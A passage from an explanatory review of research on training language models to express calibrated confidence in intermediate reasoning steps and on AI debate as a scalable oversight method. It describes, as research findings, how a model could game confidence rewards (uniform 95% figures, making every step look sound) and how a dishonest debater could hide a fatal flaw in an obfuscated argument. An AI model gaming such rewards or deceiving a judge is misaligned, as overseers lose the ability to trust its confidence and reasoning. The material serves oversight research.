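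The reward doesn't always work, either. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a similar reward. In the longest, stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. These runs were only lightly tuned. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points to a possible reason. Because the model samples its confidence as text, training can't adjust the number directly and has to rely on the reward for each attempt. In practice, the stated figures collapse to a few values.

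### A good final figure with nothing behind it

Even where this training works, it scores only the one number a model gives after its answer. Suppose a model has learned that forecasts of this kind come true 62% of the time. It can write that the plant is closed and the part will therefore run out, treat both as facts, and then state 0.62. No honest figure would score better on average. But like any single figure in a handoff, 0.62 doesn't show which step is uncertain, and another model that takes over "the part will run out" gets no indication that the claim is uncertain.

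Evidence from models that answer questions about images suggests that a model's final confidence rating can be largely independent of its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) cut chains of thought just before and just after the model expressed hesitation, kept the answer fixed, and asked the model for its confidence at both points. Confidence did not consistently drop after the hesitation. In one case the model hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

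*RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning process as well as in its answer. Confidence in the reasoning is closer to what a later step would need, but scoring the reasoning requires some way to tell whether it was sound.

### Labels for intermediate conclusions

A trainer can get labels for intermediate steps from people or from a stronger model. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, were first trained on such labels as an alternative to models that judge only complete solutions. According to Theron, a later system, Math-Shepherd, automated the labelling by sampling many continuations from a step. If seven of ten continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a value of about 0.7.

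Process reward models give credit for good steps but not for honest doubt about bad ones. A model in training could raise its score by making every step look sound. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, also object that human labels are expensive and that a fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the model it scores changes.

A deeper problem with using continuations to track support is that they measure whether the chain so far leads to the right answer, which can happen even when a step is false. The strongest models nearly always recovered from inserted errors, so continuations would give those wrong steps a value near 1. They may also give a low value to a true, well-supported claim in the middle of a hard problem because the model can't solve the rest.

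Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, used continuations to train confidence throughout a chain. Their method, RLCM, works as follows:

1. Stop a chain of thought at several preset points, force the model to answer several times at each, and record the share of correct answers.
2. Train a probe to predict that share from the model's internal state.
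3. Reward the model for a correct final answer, and also for the gap between the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers were right and at points where fewer were.

Because the gap is not a proper score, using it alone would favour a confidence of 1 at every good point and 0 at every bad one. The probe's training does use a proper score, which keeps the confidence values close to real probabilities. The extra reward pushes the model towards internal states that the probe can tell apart.

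The study compares versions that use the same probe and differ only in the score. The table shows their calibration error on three sets of competition problems.

| What the extra reward scored | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, Brier score | 0.224 | 0.317 | 0.200 |
| Intermediate points, Brier score | 0.064 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Intermediate points, confidence gap (RLCM) | 0.061 | 0.123 | 0.068 |

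Applying the same Brier score at points along the chain instead of at the end cut the error by almost half or more and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is the best evidence here that intermediate scoring helps. The improvement over the model before training is much smaller. Over five sets of mathematics problems, the average error was 0.101 before training, 0.130 after training on correctness alone and 0.091 after RLCM. So RLCM mainly prevented the increase in error caused by training on correctness alone, while keeping nearly all the gain in accuracy.

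RLCM also held up fairly well outside mathematics, with an error of 0.10 on graduate-level science questions. When Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with Damani's reward, the error of its stated confidence on those questions was 0.56. Damani and colleagues had found that their reward improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects, so this benefit seems to depend on the model and the training data. The two errors are not quite comparable, because RLCM's confidence came from a probe and the other model's came from its written answers.

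RLCM gets its confidence from a probe, so the confidence never appears in the text, and a summary or another model won't receive it unless a system adds it. The number estimates the chance of a right answer if the model stopped there, so it doesn't measure the support for an intermediate conclusion such as "the plant is closed."

### Rewarding coherence

Some requirements on stated confidence need no labels. Since a chain is never more certain than its weakest step, a trainer could penalise any trajectory confidence above the lowest step confidence. With c for step confidence and g for trajectory confidence, the penalty at step k might be:

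max(0, g_k − min(c_1, …, c_k))

A model can bring this penalty to zero without learning anything about its errors, by writing 95% for every step and every trajectory. Qwen's averages in Theron's experiment were already almost exactly that. A stricter penalty could require the trajectory confidence to equal the product of the step confidences, each conditional on the earlier steps. The model could then write 95%, 90%, 86% and so on down every chain, right or wrong. Its confidences would be coherent but still wouldn't show which chains contained errors.

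Coherence is more useful when the model is also scored on truth. If the delivery model has to multiply its step confidences and learns that the whole route holds 54% of the time, it can no longer give every step 0.99. But 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 and 1 × 0.6 × 0.9 both come to 0.54. The requirement makes the model less confident in some steps but doesn't determine which ones, so the trainer still needs labels for at least some of them.

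The model may also learn some coherence without being rewarded for it directly. When Damani and colleagues added up its confidence in rival answers to the same question, the sums clustered around 1 for the kind of questions used in training.

Too much doubt can hurt reasoning. Theron's low-confidence tags did harm when the step was correct, and a model trained to doubt itself could cause the same harm without the tags. A proper score discourages a model from stating too low a probability, since giving 0.5 to a claim with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.20 to the expected penalty. But the score doesn't control what the model does next. A model might state a calibrated 0.95 and then needlessly recheck the claim for pages, or abandon a sound line of reasoning.

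### Hedging in words, and erasing doubtful passages

Models can also be trained to express doubt in their wording. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to hedge more when their own answers vary more, a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. For each question, they sampled ten answers and scored each by the fraction of the others that did not contradict it. For example, they added "likely" to an answer that scored 0.6 and "possible" to one that scored 0.5. They then trained the model on its own answers with these hedges added.

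They scored how well the wording matched the agreement between samples, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training and 0.71 to 0.79 after it. Asking the models to hedge, without training them, produced scores of 0.55 to 0.59. For the largest model, the gain carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive outside mathematics.

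But agreement doesn't show that a conclusion is supported, which was also the problem with UProp's score. Under this training, a model that always draws the same conclusion from weak evidence would learn to call that conclusion certain. Eikema and colleagues also trained on short factual answers, at least 98% of which made a single claim. This leaves open whether such a model would hedge a conclusion in the middle of a long argument and repeat the hedge when it uses the conclusion later.

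*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* takes the opposite approach and removes uncertain passages during training. Its method, E³RL, splits each attempt into segments and measures how unsure the model was about its next words. If the model was much less sure in one segment than in the same segment of other attempts at the problem, the system deletes that segment and has the model rewrite it, up to a set number of times. Average accuracy across seven sets of mathematics problems was higher than with the best competing method, by 2.9 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one.

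That may be a good way to train a solver, but it doesn't preserve doubt. A confident mistake passes at the first attempt. If the model is uncertain about the news report, the system can have it rewrite the passage until it says fluently that the plant is closed, even though the report is as weak as before.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All these rewards require someone to know the right answer, at least during training. AI debate is a proposal for questions whose answers nobody knows. Two models argue, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case, and a person judges only the small point on which they end up disagreeing.

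In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The debater chooses sub-claims that are probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. With enough of these, the argument has many false premises, and nobody knows which ones they are.

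The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits that claim into two parts: there is no such factor below some value X, and there is none above it. The opponent knows that one part must be false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

This is the author's position in the preface paradox, with an adversary added. One side tells the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the other replies that nobody has found one. The judge can hear the same exchange about a long argument that is sound. Spot checks rarely help to distinguish the two cases, because if only one step in a thousand is wrong, they will nearly always miss it.

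Barnes and Christiano also had to change how they scored probabilities. If an honest debater gives a claim 98% and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%, a rule that picks the figure closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. They used a proper scoring rule instead.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed that the opponent should not have to find the flaw at all. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely things are. In outline:

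1. The estimator gives a probability for the prover's main claim.
2. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier figure for the main claim was too high or too low. It gains if the new figures imply an error in that direction, and loses if they imply the opposite.
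4. The prover picks a sub-claim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new figures.

Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator assigns each a 90% chance of being true and a 100% chance that exactly one is false, so the whole argument is certain to fail. To challenge this estimate, the prover needs a sub-claim whose probability is badly wrong. Whichever it picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1, so the prover gains very little and the argument remains in doubt even though neither model has located the mistake.

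This rewards coherence between premises and conclusion, with a human judgment at the end to anchor it. An estimator that assigns 95% to every claim will contradict itself as soon as the argument has several parts, and an honest prover can exploit the contradiction.

The prover's argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If all of q premises must hold, ρ is q, as in Adams's sum of uncertainties. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong.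 The authors corrected both, and the figures here follow the July 2026 version.

Without stability, a dishonest estimator could reject a sound argument by putting a little doubt on every premise. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments, including true ones. An honest estimator can still beat false arguments on average, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The number of debates needed for a clear training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for a ρ of 4 and 300 million for a ρ of 50. The amount of computation guaranteed to be enough to find the estimator's probabilities also grows about eightfold with each sub-claim added to a round.

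Beth Barnes raised the main objection in a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work. She praised the mathematics but argued that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, where the difficulty was telling long, honest arguments from long, dishonest ones. A rule that rejects both doesn't solve that problem. She was commenting on the old definition of stability, which ruled out arguments that need every step to be right. The new definition allows them, but they take a lot of computation, so much of her objection still applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical sub-claims to a proof checker and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

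*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol. The second model either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or randomly picks a sub-claim to examine, with probabilities set to give at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier one held only on average. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better on such problems. But the second model no longer states probabilities, so the newer protocol is less useful to someone who wants a probability for each intermediate conclusion.

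Experiments lag well behind the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and the smallest prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 0.5 at every level. They conclude that incentives that are good in theory are not necessarily learnable in practice. However, their models may have been too weak, their debates were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation.

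Debate in general has given more encouraging results with stronger models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, on code, logic and mathematics, provided that the judge was capable enough. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. All three subjects have answer keys, whereas in the delivery example the human judge in the last round would have to decide whether the plant is closed from the same single news report.
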